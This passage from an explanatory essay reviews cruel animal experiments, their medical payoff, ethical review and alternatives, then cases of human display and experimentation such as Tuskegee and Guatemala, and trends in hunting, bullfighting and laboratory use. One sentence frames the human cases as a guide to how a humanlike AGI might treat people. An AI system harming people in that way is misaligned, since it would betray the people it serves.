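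Harlow went on to find out what happens to monkeys that have no companions at all. He and his colleagues kept infants in steel chambers, where they saw no other animal, for three, six or twelve months from birth. One of those isolated for three months refused to eat after its release and died. Monkeys isolated for a year hardly played or moved about, and the researchers had to stop putting them with normal monkeys because the normal monkeys attacked them. Some females that grew up without mothers later ignored, injured or killed their own babies. From the late 1960s, Harlow and his student Stephen Suomi also put young monkeys alone in a steep-sided steel trough for up to six weeks. Within days most of them stopped trying to climb out and sat huddled at the bottom.

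Harlow's first experiment strengthened the psychiatrist John Bowlby's theory of attachment and the case for letting parents stay with children in hospital. Doctors had already seen that children in orphanages could do badly even when they had enough food, and Bowlby had reviewed the evidence for the World Health Organization in 1951. But nobody could separate food from touch in a human family, as Harlow did with caged monkeys.

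The value of the later experiments is less clear. The first isolation studies showed how badly monkeys need company, and a further study showed that isolated monkeys could largely recover if they lived with younger, gentler ones. By the time of the steel trough, it was already clear that prolonged isolation harmed monkeys. Harlow's purpose in that experiment was medical. He wanted an animal model of depression on which to test treatments, but no established treatment seems to have come from it. The cruellest of these experiments was therefore also one of the most applied. Arguably, the gentlest did the most to satisfy curiosity, though it still deprived infants of their mothers.

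Harlow once told a newspaper that he cared only about "whether the monkeys will turn out a property I can publish". If that was true, his motive was ambition rather than curiosity. But he enjoyed shocking people and may not have meant it, and he could have chosen easier subjects than love if he had cared only about publishing.

Experiments on maternal separation continued long after Harlow's death in 1981. In 2022 the Harvard neuroscientist Margaret Livingstone reported that mother monkeys that had lost their newborns became attached to soft toys. More than 250 researchers asked the journal that published her paper to retract it on ethical grounds.

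### Richter's rats

Curt Richter, who studied animal behaviour at Johns Hopkins University, came closer to pure curiosity. In a 1953 essay, *Free Research versus Design Research*, he complained that grant committees wanted detailed plans, and defended scientists who follow up whatever they notice. His swimming experiment started this way, when a rat in his laboratory died suddenly and strangely after a colleague trimmed its whiskers.

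The death reminded Richter of "voodoo death", the physiologist Walter Cannon's term for reports of people who died soon after learning that someone had cursed them. Cannon thought that prolonged terror killed them by overstimulating the body's emergency system, which makes the heart race. Richter wanted to know whether animals under sudden stress died the same way.

Curt Richter put rats one at a time into tall, smooth-sided glass cylinders of water and timed how long they swam before they drowned. A jet of water kept them from resting by floating. His paper, *On the Phenomenon of Sudden Death in Animals and Man* (1957), reports that tame rats in warm water usually lasted about 60 hours. When he trimmed the whiskers of twelve tame rats before putting them in the water, three died within minutes and the others swam for 40 hours or more. He then did the same to 34 recently trapped wild rats,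 and all of them died within fifteen minutes.

Electrodes on some of the wild rats showed their hearts slowing before they died, the opposite of what Cannon's theory predicted. Richter concluded that they had died of something like hopelessness, because they could neither fight nor escape. To test this, he repeatedly held wild rats briefly and let them go, or put them in the water and took them out. These rats then swam about as long as tame ones.

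Popular accounts often turn the experiment into a lesson about hope, in which rescued rats swim for 60 hours instead of 15 minutes. They usually leave out that tame rats normally swam that long without having been rescued. Richter's own explanation of how a curse could kill a person is also doubtful. The rats that died quickly were wild, had just been handled roughly and had lost their whiskers, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered. In 1978 Hughes, Stein and Lynch argued that the rats might simply have drowned, since a rat's heart also slows when it dives.

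In Richter's experiment, some rats died within minutes of being trapped in a jar of water, while others swam for two and a half days until they were too exhausted to keep their heads up. Nobody needed the results for any practical purpose. Richter could have studied something else for the same salary, and his essay suggests he would have resented anyone who told him to.

Scientists still make rodents swim, though for minutes rather than days. In the forced swim test, which Roger Porsolt and his colleagues introduced in 1977, a mouse or rat swims in a container that it cannot climb out of. Researchers treat the time it spends floating as a sign of despair, and antidepressants usually reduce that time. Critics say a floating mouse may just be saving energy. The Home Office recorded 93 procedures of this kind in 2025, all for basic research on the nervous system. However, 53 of them were really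 memory tests in which researchers had removed the platform that the mouse was looking for.

### Does medicine depend on it?

The best defence of curiosity-driven animal research is that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will matter. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eyelid of young kittens shut to find out whether the brain needs experience to develop normal vision. When they opened the eye months later, the kittens were almost blind in it, although the eye itself was healthy. Adult cats given the same treatment could see normally. These results helped persuade doctors to remove cataracts from babies' eyes within weeks of birth, before the damage to their vision becomes permanent.

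Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps tried to show that this was typical in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976). They asked specialists to choose the ten most important advances in treating heart and lung disease since the 1940s, such as open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. They and their advisers then picked out 529 key articles that had made these advances possible. In 41% of these, the scientists had shown no interest in a clinical problem at the time.

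Critics have mostly objected to the method. Richard Smith argued in the British Medical Journal in 1987 that the choice of key articles depended too much on the judgement of Comroe, Dripps and their advisers. In 2003 Jonathan Grant and his colleagues tried to repeat the exercise for newborn care, using citations instead of experts' opinions, and found that only 2% to 21% of the important papers were basic research. Basic research also includes work without animals, so even the original figure does not measure how much medicine owes to animal experiments.

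A more serious problem is that Comroe and Dripps started with successes, so their work can't show how often basic research leads to one. In 2003, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and her colleagues started with the research instead. They took 101 articles from leading basic-science journals, published between 1979 and 1983, in which researchers had explicitly promised a medical use. About twenty years later, 27 of the discoveries had reached a randomised trial, five had led to a licensed treatment, and one of those treatments was in wide use.

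*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) drew on 122 earlier reviews, covering 54 diseases, to follow treatments from animals to patients. Of the treatments that scientists had first tried in animals at least ten years earlier, 50% had reached some kind of human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% official approval. The approval rate was 20% for cancer but 1% for heart disease and stroke.

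People often quote the same review for a more encouraging number, an 86% "concordance" between animal and human results. This number compares the share of positive results in the two kinds of study. If 80% of animal studies of a drug are positive and 69% of human studies are, the ratio is 0.86. It is not the chance that a treatment that works in animals will work in people, and it can be high just because researchers in both fields prefer to publish positive results. In the review's own data, 79% of animal studies were positive, but only 50% of randomised trials were.

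Ineichen and colleagues think weak design in both animal studies and early human trials explains much of the drop. Researchers have often tested stroke drugs on young, healthy animals, whereas most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals got the drug after about nine and a half minutes and patients after about nineteen. For nearly a third of the treatments that reached patients, the first animal study was published after the first human study, so the animal study could not have been the reason for trying the treatment in people.

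*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) gives a still lower figure. It reviews 1,257 studies of sudden injuries, such as burns and spinal damage, in rats, mice and other small animals. A fifth of the studies led to human trials. Of 83 drugs with enough clinical data to judge, regulators approved only three as the first of their kind for the injury studied, and 29 for some other condition. Only 18% of the studies described an adequate method of randomly assigning animals to groups. The review covers one difficult field and studies published up to 2010, so it does not give a success rate for animal research as a whole.

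A low success rate is not in itself a reason to stop animal experiments. Most ideas for new drugs fail however scientists test them, and a few successes can save many lives. These reviews also follow particular treatments, whereas basic research is defended for the understanding it produces, which may help medicine in less direct ways that the reviews would miss. This defence is a good argument for funding a broad range of basic research, some of it on animals. It is a much weaker argument for any single experiment, because almost any experiment might turn out to be useful, including a painless one on a different question.

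### Who decides whether an experiment is worth it

Most rich countries require a review before an animal experiment starts. In Britain, a committee at the university or company looks at the plan, and the Home Office then decides whether to license the project. The reviewers estimate how much the animals will suffer and weigh this against the expected benefit.

In 1986, the biologist Patrick Bateson proposed judging animal experiments with a cube whose three dimensions are the animals' suffering, the quality of the research and the chance of a benefit. Reviewers should refuse an experiment that combines high suffering with poor quality or little chance of benefit, and accept more suffering only when quality and the chance of benefit are higher. When Pandora Pound and Christine Nicol applied the cube in 2018 to past animal studies of six treatments, they judged that fewer than 7% of the studies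 would have been permissible. Unlike the original reviewers, they knew how the treatments had turned out.

The benefits of basic research are the hardest to predict. EU law requires an assessment of whether the expected outcome justifies the harm and "may ultimately benefit" people, animals or the environment, and a wide range of research can meet that standard. The law is stricter about suffering and, with rare exceptions, forbids severe suffering that is likely to be long-lasting and can't be relieved. Its examples of "severe" procedures, the worst category, include swimming to exhaustion and prolonged isolation of sociable species such as monkeys, so Richter's experiment and much of Harlow's work would fall into that category.

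Reviewers also apply the three Rs, which William Russell and Rex Burch set out in *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (1959). Replacement means using a method without animals, reduction means using no more animals than are needed to answer the question, and refinement means causing less pain and distress, for example with better pain relief or housing. Reduction and refinement can conflict, because using the same monkey in several experiments reduces the number of monkeys but means each one undergoes more procedures.

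Britain allows animal experiments only where no alternative is available. But the Rawle Report, an official review in 2023, found that people at several stages of the approval process often did not know enough about alternatives to judge whether one would work, particularly for academic research. A more basic limit of the three Rs is that they cover how scientists answer a question, not whether it is worth asking. A reviewer could have told Richter to use fewer rats and take them out of the water sooner. To stop him, the reviewer would have had to decide that the answer was not worth having, and scientists on a review committee may be reluctant to say that about a colleague's work.

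### When a substitute exists

The UK government published a strategy in 2025 to end the use of animals in science "in all but exceptional circumstances". It promised a national centre to validate alternative methods, annual reports on progress and £30 million for a new research hub. In the United States, the FDA published a plan in April 2025 to phase out animal tests for monoclonal antibodies, a large class of drugs. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, said in May 2025 that it would prioritise methods based on human biology.

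Laboratories are first replacing the animal tests that answer one narrow question. They can test whether a chemical irritates skin on human skin cells grown in a dish, and can check an injectable drug for fever-causing contaminants using human blood cells instead of a rabbit. Companies will generally use whatever test regulators accept. In 2025 British laboratories did no animal tests for skin or eye irritation to meet UK rules, and no standard rabbit fever tests. They used 31 mice to test whether substances cause skin allergies, another test that the government wants to end.

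But animal tests can continue after they are no longer needed. Laboratories once made many antibodies by injecting tumour cells into a mouse's abdomen, which swelled with fluid that staff then drained. They can now grow the cells in a flask instead, and Britain recorded no use of the mouse method in 2025. The EU still recorded 35,981 uses in 2023, of which 95% were classed as severe and 98.5% were in France. EU countries also used animals 17,770 times in fever tests, although substitutes exist for most cases. Ireland used more rabbits than before, partly because its scientists were checking that the replacement worked. ECEAE, a coalition of European campaign groups, particularly criticises using animals where regulators already accept another method.

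Cost, habit and conflicting rules in different countries probably explain much of this, rather than a wish to hurt mice. A company that sells worldwide may keep doing an animal test because one large market still requires it. Regulators can also increase animal use. Use under EU laws on industrial chemicals rose by 41% between 2018 and 2023, possibly because officials had asked companies for data missing from earlier applications.

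Replacing animals will take longer in tests that study effects on the whole body over a long time. The UK government says no substitute is good enough yet for testing whether a substance causes cancer after long exposure, harms a developing foetus, affects fertility or damages the nervous system. Some animal studies of long-term effects last two years, which cells in a dish cannot reproduce. EU figures fit this pattern, since tests for harm to reproduction and to the developing foetus each rose by more than 40% between 2018 and 2023, while many simpler tests declined.

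The British plan also aims to cut the use of dogs and monkeys in tests of human medicines by at least 35% by 2030. In Times Higher Education's *Rapid reduction in animal tests 'push too hard', scientists warn*, academics called the plan's targets unrealistic and arbitrary. Procedures on monkeys rose by 15% in 2025, and those on dogs by 9%. Experts in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *The long road to replacing animals in pharmaceutical research* doubt that animal use can ever end completely. A speaker quoted in Understanding Animal Research's *Government publishes alternatives strategy* (2025) predicts that it will not end in their lifetime. The organisation exists to explain and defend animal research, so the pessimism is unsurprising, but the technical obstacles are real. But substitutes are sometimes better than animals. A computer model of human heart cells predicted which drugs would disturb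 the heartbeat with 89% accuracy, compared with up to 75% for animal studies.

Animals are hardest to replace in basic research, because scientists often don't know what they are looking for. A computer model of a mouse can only contain what people already know or assume about mice. Human tissue in a dish can produce unexpected results, and is often a better guide to human disease than animals are, but scientists can't use it to study behavior, such as how a mouse finds its way through a maze or reacts to being separated from its mother.

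Whether a substitute for animal experiments will do depends on what the scientist is curious about. Someone who wants to know how neglect affects children can learn more from studies of children who left Romanian orphanages for foster families than from monkeys in steel chambers. But a scientist who is curious about monkeys themselves has to study monkeys. They could do so harmlessly by watching them in the wild, but that would leave some questions unanswered, including whether an infant monkey would rather have milk or something soft to hold.

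## Have people been displayed and experimented on for similar reasons?

People have displayed and experimented on other people for reasons much like those behind menageries and animal laboratories. These cases test whether the motives depend on the victim belonging to another species. They also test how much difference it makes when victims can explain that they object, as people can and monkeys can't. Anyone who uses the treatment of animals to predict how a humanlike AGI would treat people needs to know this.

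### People on show

Roman crowds watched men fight as well as animals. Most gladiators were slaves, prisoners of war or convicts, though some free men volunteered for money and fame. Because gladiators were expensive to train, many losers survived. By one estimate, a man died in about one fight in five in the first century AD. Spectators knew that gladiators were human, because they followed their careers and called on the sponsor to spare losers who had fought bravely. But gladiators were disgraced under Roman law, and people who admired a man's courage could still enjoy watching him risk his life.

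In 1810 Hendrik Cesars and Alexander Dunlop, a military surgeon, brought a Khoekhoe servant named Sarah Baartman from the Cape Colony to London. They advertised her as the "Hottentot Venus" and charged two shillings a visit. People came mainly to stare at her large buttocks, and some poked her to check that they were real. Zachary Macaulay and other abolitionists went to court to free her. When officials questioned her in Dutch, she reportedly said she had come willingly and would get half the profits, and the case failed. Historians doubt that she could speak freely, since she had few ways to support herself in London without the men who exhibited her.

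Baartman later moved to Paris, where an animal trainer put her on show. The naturalist Georges Cuvier examined her at the Jardin des Plantes, which had taken in the animals from Versailles. After she died at the end of 1815, he dissected her body and preserved her brain and genitals. He noted that she had a good memory and spoke Dutch and some English, but compared her movements to a monkey's. A Paris museum displayed her remains until the 1970s, and France returned them to South Africa in 2002.

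Carl Hagenbeck, the German animal dealer who later built a zoo without bars, began exhibiting people in 1874 with a group of Sami and their reindeer. He promised to show the public the authentic daily life of distant peoples, and anthropologists in Berlin measured his performers, most of whom had contracts and wages. In 1880 his agent recruited eight Inuit from Labrador, although the missionaries there objected. One of the eight, Abraham Ulrikab, went partly to pay off his debts, and kept a diary describing the crowds and his longing for home. Nobody vaccinated the group in time, and by January 1881 all eight had died of smallpox.

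Hagenbeck soon returned to the business. In 1901 the German government stopped exhibitors from recruiting in its colonies, partly because officials feared that performers would go home with less respect for Europeans. Shows with people from elsewhere lasted until about the 1930s, by which time films offered a cheaper way to see foreign places.

Ota Benga, a young Mbuti man from the Congo, was exhibited at the 1904 world's fair in St. Louis before he came to the Bronx Zoo. In September 1906 the zoo's director, William Hornaday, put him in the Monkey House, with a sign giving his height and weight. Benga shared a cage with an orangutan, according to CUNY Academic Commons' *Ota Benga*, and newspapers spread the idea that he was not fully human.

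Black ministers protested immediately. The Hill's *Bronx Zoo apologizes for displaying African man in 1906 exhibit* quotes James Gordon, who ran an orphanage, as saying that his race was "depressed enough, without exhibiting one of us with the apes". Hornaday told the mayor that the ministers were seeking notoriety, according to Artdaily. Benga resisted too. Mental Floss' *In 1906, the Bronx Zoo Put a Black Man on Display* describes a letter in which Samuel Verner, who had brought Benga to America, suggested a sedative for Benga's outbursts. The display in the Monkey House ended after several days, and Gordon took Benga into the orphanage on 28 September. Benga refused to let visitors look at him there. He killed himself in 1916. Cristián Samper, the president of the society that runs the zoo, apologised in 2020.

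The exhibitors wanted money, and Hornaday presumably wanted visitors and attention for his zoo. Most of the public came to see someone unusual. Like zoo visitors, they needed the person to stay where they could look, though they didn't need the person to suffer. Abundance would have removed the exhibitors' reason to sell tickets and the performers' reason to sign contracts, but the public would still have wanted to come and look.

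### Forty years without treatment

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study in Macon County, Alabama, to find out what syphilis does to Black men if nobody treats it. CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* counts 600 men, 399 with syphilis and 201 without. The researchers did not infect anyone. They planned to finish in six months but continued for forty years.

*Racism and Research* (Brandt, 1978) uses the agency's letters to show how its doctors deceived the men into thinking they were patients. The doctors said they were treating "bad blood", a local name for syphilis and other ailments, but gave out drugs that were ineffective or too weak. They described a painful spinal tap, which they wanted only for diagnosis, as a "special free treatment". One doctor wrote in 1933, "We have no further interest in these patients until they die." The doctors later offered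 burial money so that the men's families would allow autopsies.

The researchers also kept other people from treating the men. In 1934 they asked local Black doctors not to treat them. When the army told some of the men to start treatment in 1941, the researchers gave the draft board 256 names to exempt from treatment, and the board agreed. Penicillin was the preferred treatment for syphilis by 1943, but the researchers never offered it. By 1952 almost 30% of the men had obtained some penicillin elsewhere, though only 7.5% had received an adequate dose. Brandt reports that at least 28 men, and perhaps more than 100, died directly of syphilis.

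The researchers published their results for decades, so none of this was secret from doctors. The Standard's *Syphilis study whistleblower Peter Buxtun dies at 86* reports that a CDC official said in 2022 that American medicine "completely accepted" the study. Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service, complained in 1966, and officials called him to a meeting and berated him. In 1969 a committee spent three hours and ten minutes discussing whether to stop the study, and decided to continue it. The Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge I* (1973) quotes an official who admitted a year after that meeting that nothing more they could learn from the study would cure or prevent a single infectious case, but who still recommended continuing it.

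Buxtun finally gave documents to an Associated Press reporter. The reporter passed them to a colleague, Jean Heller, whose story appeared in July 1972, according to PBS's *Tuskegee syphilis study whistleblower dies at age 86*. The government ended the study that November.

### Deliberate infection in Guatemala

From 1946 to 1948 doctors from the same agency deliberately exposed people in Guatemala to syphilis, gonorrhoea and chancroid, another sexually transmitted disease. They wanted to know whether penicillin or a new chemical wash could prevent infection after sex. The fullest account, the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues' *"Ethically Impossible"* (2011), counts 1,308 people whom the researchers exposed, including soldiers, prisoners and psychiatric patients, and finds evidence of treatment for only 678 of them. The team also tested the blood of thousands of others,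 including children from an orphanage.

John Cutler, who led the work, first had infected sex workers sleep with soldiers and prisoners. Too few men became infected for a useful test, so he turned to harsher methods. Doctors scraped the skin of men's penises with a needle and held a syphilis-soaked pad on the wound. They also injected syphilis through the back of the neck into the spinal fluid of seven women with epilepsy. One lost the use of her legs for more than two months. Cutler recorded 83 deaths during the experiments, but it is unclear how many the experiments caused.

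The work had official support in both countries. An American research panel approved the grant, and Guatemala's health ministry, army and hospitals cooperated in return for medicines, equipment and training. Thomas Parran, the US Surgeon General, followed the work and reportedly said that "we couldn't do such an experiment in this country."

Cutler worked hard to keep the project secret. In April 1947 a science editor wrote in the New York Times that it would be "ethically impossible" to inject people with living syphilis germs. Cutler saw the article and told his supervisor that only people who could be "trusted not to talk" should know about it. He never published the results of the infections, but in 1990 he gave his papers to the University of Pittsburgh. The historian Susan Reverby found them there in 2003 and presented her findings in 2010. President Obama apologised to Guatemala later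 that year.

### What the researchers wanted

The letters from both projects contain several motives:

| Motive | Tuskegee | Guatemala |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific interest | A rare chance to follow untreated syphilis until death | Cutler's wish to study syphilis in humans as "pure science" |
| Career | Papers every four to six years | No published infection results, but later promotion |
| Race | A belief that syphilis was almost a different disease in Black people | A belief that Indian prisoners needed no explanation |
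| State | Hope of improving syphilis control | Hope of keeping soldiers fit for duty |

The military motive in Guatemala comes closest to a material need. In 1942 or 1943 Joseph Earle Moore, a leading syphilis expert, estimated that the American forces would lose seven million days of service a year to gonorrhoea. But the war was over when Cutler arrived in Guatemala, and a need for better prevention does not explain why he didn't ask his subjects' permission. In 1943 and 1944 he and several colleagues had studied gonorrhoea at a federal prison in Terre Haute, Indiana, using volunteers who were told about the risks.

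Scientific interest seems to have lasted longer than the practical aim. In September 1947 the prevention study was going badly, and Cutler's supervisor warned that the agency might not want to pay for the rest of it. Cutler answered that they could justify continuing it as pure science. He may have meant it, or he may have been trying to save his project. Either way, he thought his superiors would accept knowledge for its own sake as a reason to infect people.

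Curiosity is a weaker explanation of the later years at Tuskegee. The advisory panel found no written plan for the study, and when men in the comparison group caught syphilis, the researchers moved them into the syphilis group. Someone who cared mainly about the answer should have minded this. Habit and the agency's reluctance to admit that it had wasted decades and lives probably did more to keep the study going.

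Money may also have mattered at the start. Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study* says the project began with treatment and changed when costs rose, but Brandt finds that the doctors never intended to treat the infected men they selected. If the encyclopedia is right, a richer health service might have cured the men instead of watching them.

Race influenced the choice of victims and, at Tuskegee, the research question. Doctors assumed that Black men were promiscuous and would not seek treatment, so leaving them untreated seemed natural. But the men were so eager for care that few dropped out. Researchers in Guatemala had similar prejudices, and a colleague advised Cutler that explanations would only confuse Indian prisoners. However, Cutler rejected the theory that Central American Indians were immune to syphilis.

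### Did they see their victims as human?

Brandt concludes that the Tuskegee researchers undoubtedly "regarded their subjects as less than human". This is a common explanation of cruelty. If it is right, we can learn little about the species boundary from these cases, because the perpetrators did not see their victims as human.

Some philosophers and psychologists doubt this explanation. Kate Manne and Paul Bloom point out that Nazi propaganda called Jews treacherous and criminal, which would be odd things to say about an animal. *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution* (Enock, Tipper and Over, 2021) tested a milder version of the theory, that people think outsiders have fewer of the emotions found only in humans. Most of the earlier evidence came from pleasant emotions, such as hope, and painful but decent ones, such as remorse, so Enock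 and her colleagues suspected that people had simply thought better of their own side.

Thirteen online experiments involved 1,690 people. The first six used emotions like those in the earlier research and partly reproduced its results. The next six added nasty human emotions, such as arrogance, contempt and pleasure at another's misfortune. Participants thought that outsiders, such as criminals and people who refused vaccines, felt these more strongly than their own group did. The final experiment divided strangers into two arbitrary groups after they had guessed the number of dots in some pictures, and found much the same. Participants seemed to think that outsiders were just as human as their own group, but worse people.

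However, the same participants rated all seven outside groups as less human than their own when asked directly with a picture scale of human evolution. The experiments did not cover race or nationality, and no participant had power over the groups they judged. Ma et al. found that dislike and a denial of human emotions seem to operate together, especially where relations between groups are worst. Other research has found that dehumanising people makes others more willing to harm them for gain, but not as punishment. A medical experiment is harm for gain, so evidence about hatred may not apply to it.

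The records of the syphilis studies are better evidence about these particular researchers. The Tuskegee doctors lied to the men about the purpose of the study, which nobody needs to do with a laboratory rat. To keep the men in the study, the doctors had to understand their fears and hopes, including their wish for a decent funeral. In 1950 one of the doctors, O. C. Wenger, admitted that the study had shortened the men's lives. He wrote that the researchers had "a high moral obligation" to the dead, and concluded that they should make the study as good as possible.

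Moore evidently understood consent but did not insist on it for everyone. In 1943 he explained that nobody had seriously considered psychiatric patients for the Terre Haute experiments because such patients could not consent. He nevertheless advised the Tuskegee study and chaired the panel that approved the Guatemala grant. The original plan in Guatemala was to use prisoners, and Cutler began experimenting at the psychiatric hospital later.

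Most of the people who used the victims probably saw them as human, but not as important enough to count equally. The victims were poor, colonised, imprisoned or ill, and the people in charge of them had the backing of a court, a zoo, a hospital or a government. The motives for displaying and experimenting on animals can extend to people, but not easily. Laboratories openly use millions of animals a year, whereas Cutler had to go abroad, choose people with little power and hide what he was doing.

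### Consent and review

In August 1947, while Cutler was infecting people in Guatemala, American judges in Nuremberg gave their verdict on 23 doctors and officials tried for experiments in Nazi concentration camps. Their judgment included ten rules, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Others require that an experiment promise results that are good for society and unobtainable in another way, that it avoid unnecessary suffering, and that the subject be able to stop it.

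The Nuremberg judges thought that ethical researchers already followed such rules, a claim the Presidential Commission calls highly exaggerated. The code also had no means of enforcement. Cutler continued his experiments for more than a year after the judgment, and the Tuskegee study went on for twenty-five years. When the committee voted in 1969 to continue the Tuskegee study, the government was already sending guidelines on protecting human subjects to institutions that received its grants.

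The Tuskegee study led Congress to pass the National Research Act in 1974, which required institutions with federal grants to have boards that review human research in advance. The act also set up a commission that wrote the Belmont Report (1979), which rests on three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent and extra protection for people who cannot give it. Beneficence requires researchers to limit harm and weigh the risks against the benefits. Justice forbids them to choose people just because they are poor, confined or easy to manipulate, as the researchers did in Alabama and Guatemala.

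A board that reviews animal experiments also weighs harm against benefit, but animals have no right to refuse. The consent requirement lets a healthy adult refuse to take part in a medical study even if the experiment would save thousands of lives and hurt very little.

### Sympathy and power

Some of the people who tried to stop these practices had nothing to gain. Macaulay was not Khoekhoe, and Buxtun lost his employer's goodwill by objecting. The obvious explanation is sympathy, or at least a sense of justice. The public anger of 1972 was probably sincere too, since most readers of Heller's story had never met anyone from Macon County.

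But sympathy alone achieved little inside the institutions. Buxtun complained for years without effect, and the study ended only when the government faced public embarrassment. By then Black Americans had much more political power than in 1932, when hardly any of the men at Tuskegee could vote. Five of the nine members of the advisory panel were Black. The civil rights lawyer Fred Gray sued on behalf of the men and their families, and in 1974 the government settled for $10 million. It also gave the survivors medical care for life, and later extended that care to wives, widows and children.

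The victims' ability to speak did not protect them by itself. Baartman's own words helped her exhibitors win in court, although she may have had little choice about what she said. The Tuskegee men could have objected, but the doctors kept them from knowing what there was to object to. Benga's protests led to a proposal to sedate him, and he got out only with the help of the ministers, who could speak to newspapers and officials.

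The Guatemalan victims are the most useful comparison, because the same agency and some of the same doctors harmed them. An American president apologized to them too. But they were not American voters, and in 2012 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit on their behalf because the US government is immune from claims over injuries suffered abroad. The delay also made their case harder, since many had died before Reverby opened Cutler's files.

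## Do these harms fade as societies grow richer?

People who worry about their next meal may have little concern to spare for animals. If so, people should harm animals less as their society grows richer. But money also pays for safaris, zoo tickets and laboratories. If people want these for leisure, status and knowledge, growth should sustain or increase the harm.

Both effects can operate in the same country, since a richer public contains more people who can afford to shoot a lion and perhaps more who want to stop them. It also matters whether we count people or animals. The number of animals harmed in a year is

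*H* = *N* × *p* × *h*

where *N* is the population, *p* is the share of people who take part, and *h* is the number of animals each of them harms. A practice can lose popularity while the number of animals stays the same or rises.

| Series | Total at start | Total at end | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hunters aged 16 and over, 1991–2016 | 14.1 million | 11.5 million | 7.4% to 4.5% |
| American anglers aged 16 and over, 1991–2016 | 35.6 million | 35.8 million | 19% to 14% |
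| French hunters, mid-1970s to early 2020s | About 2.2 million | About 1 million | About 4% to 1.5% |
| Bullfights in Spanish rings, 2007–2023 | 3,651 | 1,474 | About 80 to 31 per million people |
| Procedures on animals in Great Britain, 1971–2025 | About 5.6 million | 2.54 million | About 103 to 38 per thousand people |

Every rate in the table fell, and people grew richer over most of these periods. This seems to support the idea that wealth reduces harm, but the details are less encouraging.

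### Hunting and fishing

Average income in the United States rose by more than 40% between 1991 and 2016, while the share of adults who hunted fell by well over a third. Americans who stop hunting mostly blame a lack of time, poor health or having nowhere to hunt, all of which become more common as people age and move to cities, so sympathy for animals may have had little to do with the decline. The US Fish and Wildlife Service counted 14.4 million hunters and 39.9 million anglers in its 2022 survey, but it had changed its methods and warns against comparing those figures with earlier ones.

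Shooting in Britain shows how *h* can rise. Gamekeepers rear and release pheasants for paying guests to shoot, and the number they release has grown roughly ninefold since the early 1960s, to between 30 and 50 million a year. People eat many of them, but chicken is much cheaper. Trophy hunting depends even less on how many people hunt. South Africa has so few foreign clients that their number could double without visibly changing the share of Americans who hunt.

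Recreational fishing probably harms more animals than hunting, bullfighting, zoos and laboratories combined. In 2004 Steven Cooke and Ian Cowx estimated that anglers worldwide catch about 47 billion fish a year and release nearly two-thirds of them. The estimate is very rough because they extrapolated from Canadian catches, but even a tenth of it would be many times the number of animals in laboratories.

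In industrialised countries about one person in ten fishes for pleasure, according to a 2015 study by Robert Arlinghaus and his colleagues. Arlinghaus has also described a typical life cycle for inland fisheries, in which people in poor countries fish mainly for food. As incomes rise, they buy their food and fish for fun, and in highly urban societies some lose interest. If this is right, economic growth first replaces fishing for food with fishing for sport, and most of that change may be still to come in large countries such as India and Brazil.

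An angler who releases a fish evidently did not need it for food, and the fish may still die. In a 2005 review of 274 estimates, Aaron Bartholomew and James Bohnsack found that an average of 18% of released fish died. The German law that requires zoos to have a reasonable cause for killing an animal also covers anglers. The authorities generally accept food as a cause but not amusement, so an angler who plans to put every fish back can face prosecution. Most countries instead encourage anglers to release their catch to conserve fish.

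### Bullfights

The number of bullfights in Spain fell fastest when the country became poorer. Between 2007 and 2013, average income fell by about a tenth, town councils cut their subsidies, and the number of bullfights in rings fell from 3,651 to 1,858. Over the next decade incomes recovered and the number fell more slowly, to 1,474. The recession seems to have removed the money that kept small-town fights going, whereas it should have helped bullfighting if hardship made people callous. Those fights did not return when incomes recovered, so tastes or politics had probably changed too. Spaniards also hold well over 15,000 festivals a year in which people run from bulls or taunt them in the streets, and these did not decline.

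Bullfighting is thriving in Madrid, Spain's richest region, where the regional government promotes it. Comunidad de Madrid (2025) reported 1,008,226 spectators at 62 events that year in Las Ventas, the city's main ring, its highest total in a decade. The ring averaged more than 95% full during the 2026 San Isidro festival and sold out on 19 days, according to Comunidad de Madrid (2026). The same government runs a programme that held 114 bullfighting events in 26 towns between 2021 and 2025. According to Comunidad de Madrid (2026), the programme brought bullfighting back to three towns that had lost it. So although bullfighting has declined nationally, its audience has become concentrated in Madrid, and public money has helped to slow the decline.

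### Zoos and laboratories

There is no consistent worldwide record of zoo attendance. London Zoo drew about three million visitors in 1950, when people queued to see a polar bear cub named Brumas, and now draws little more than a million a year. But many safari parks and aquariums have opened since, so the decline at one zoo does not show that the British have lost interest in captive animals.

Economic growth has increased the display of captive animals in China. The China Cetacean Alliance, a coalition of animal-protection groups, counted about 39 marine parks with captive whales and dolphins in 2015 and about 80 in 2019, and the number of captive animals roughly doubled to 1,000. Meanwhile, some countries that had been rich for longer were turning against such parks. Canada banned the breeding and most new captivity of whales and dolphins in 2019, and a 2021 French law set a deadline of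 December 2026 for ending dolphin shows.

The number of animal experiments grew with wealth before it declined. British scientists did fewer than 100,000 a year around 1910 and about 5.6 million in 1971. Home Office counts under the present law, which dates from 1986, fell until 2001, rose to a peak in 2015, and then fell to their lowest level yet in 2025. Most of the increase after 2001 came from breeding genetically altered mice, a use of animals that hardly existed before the 1980s.

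The comparison with 1971 is rough because the law defined an experiment differently then. The Home Office's *Annual statistics of scientific procedures on living animals, Great Britain 2023* warns that even some figures from before 2014 are not comparable with later ones. The Home Office attributes the totals to several factors, including research priorities, the economic climate and new technology. Public concern may influence some of these, but the totals can't be used to measure how much. British figures also leave out growth in other countries. Taylor and Alvarez's worldwide estimates rose by 37% between 2005 and 2015, about three times as fast as the world's population.

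### What the law forbids

Bans give better evidence of disapproval than falling attendance, because somebody has to propose them and win a vote.

| Law | What it does | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Cruelty to Animals Act 1835 | Bans baiting and places for animal fights | Later laws replaced it and kept the ban; organisers of fights in England and Wales now risk five years in prison |
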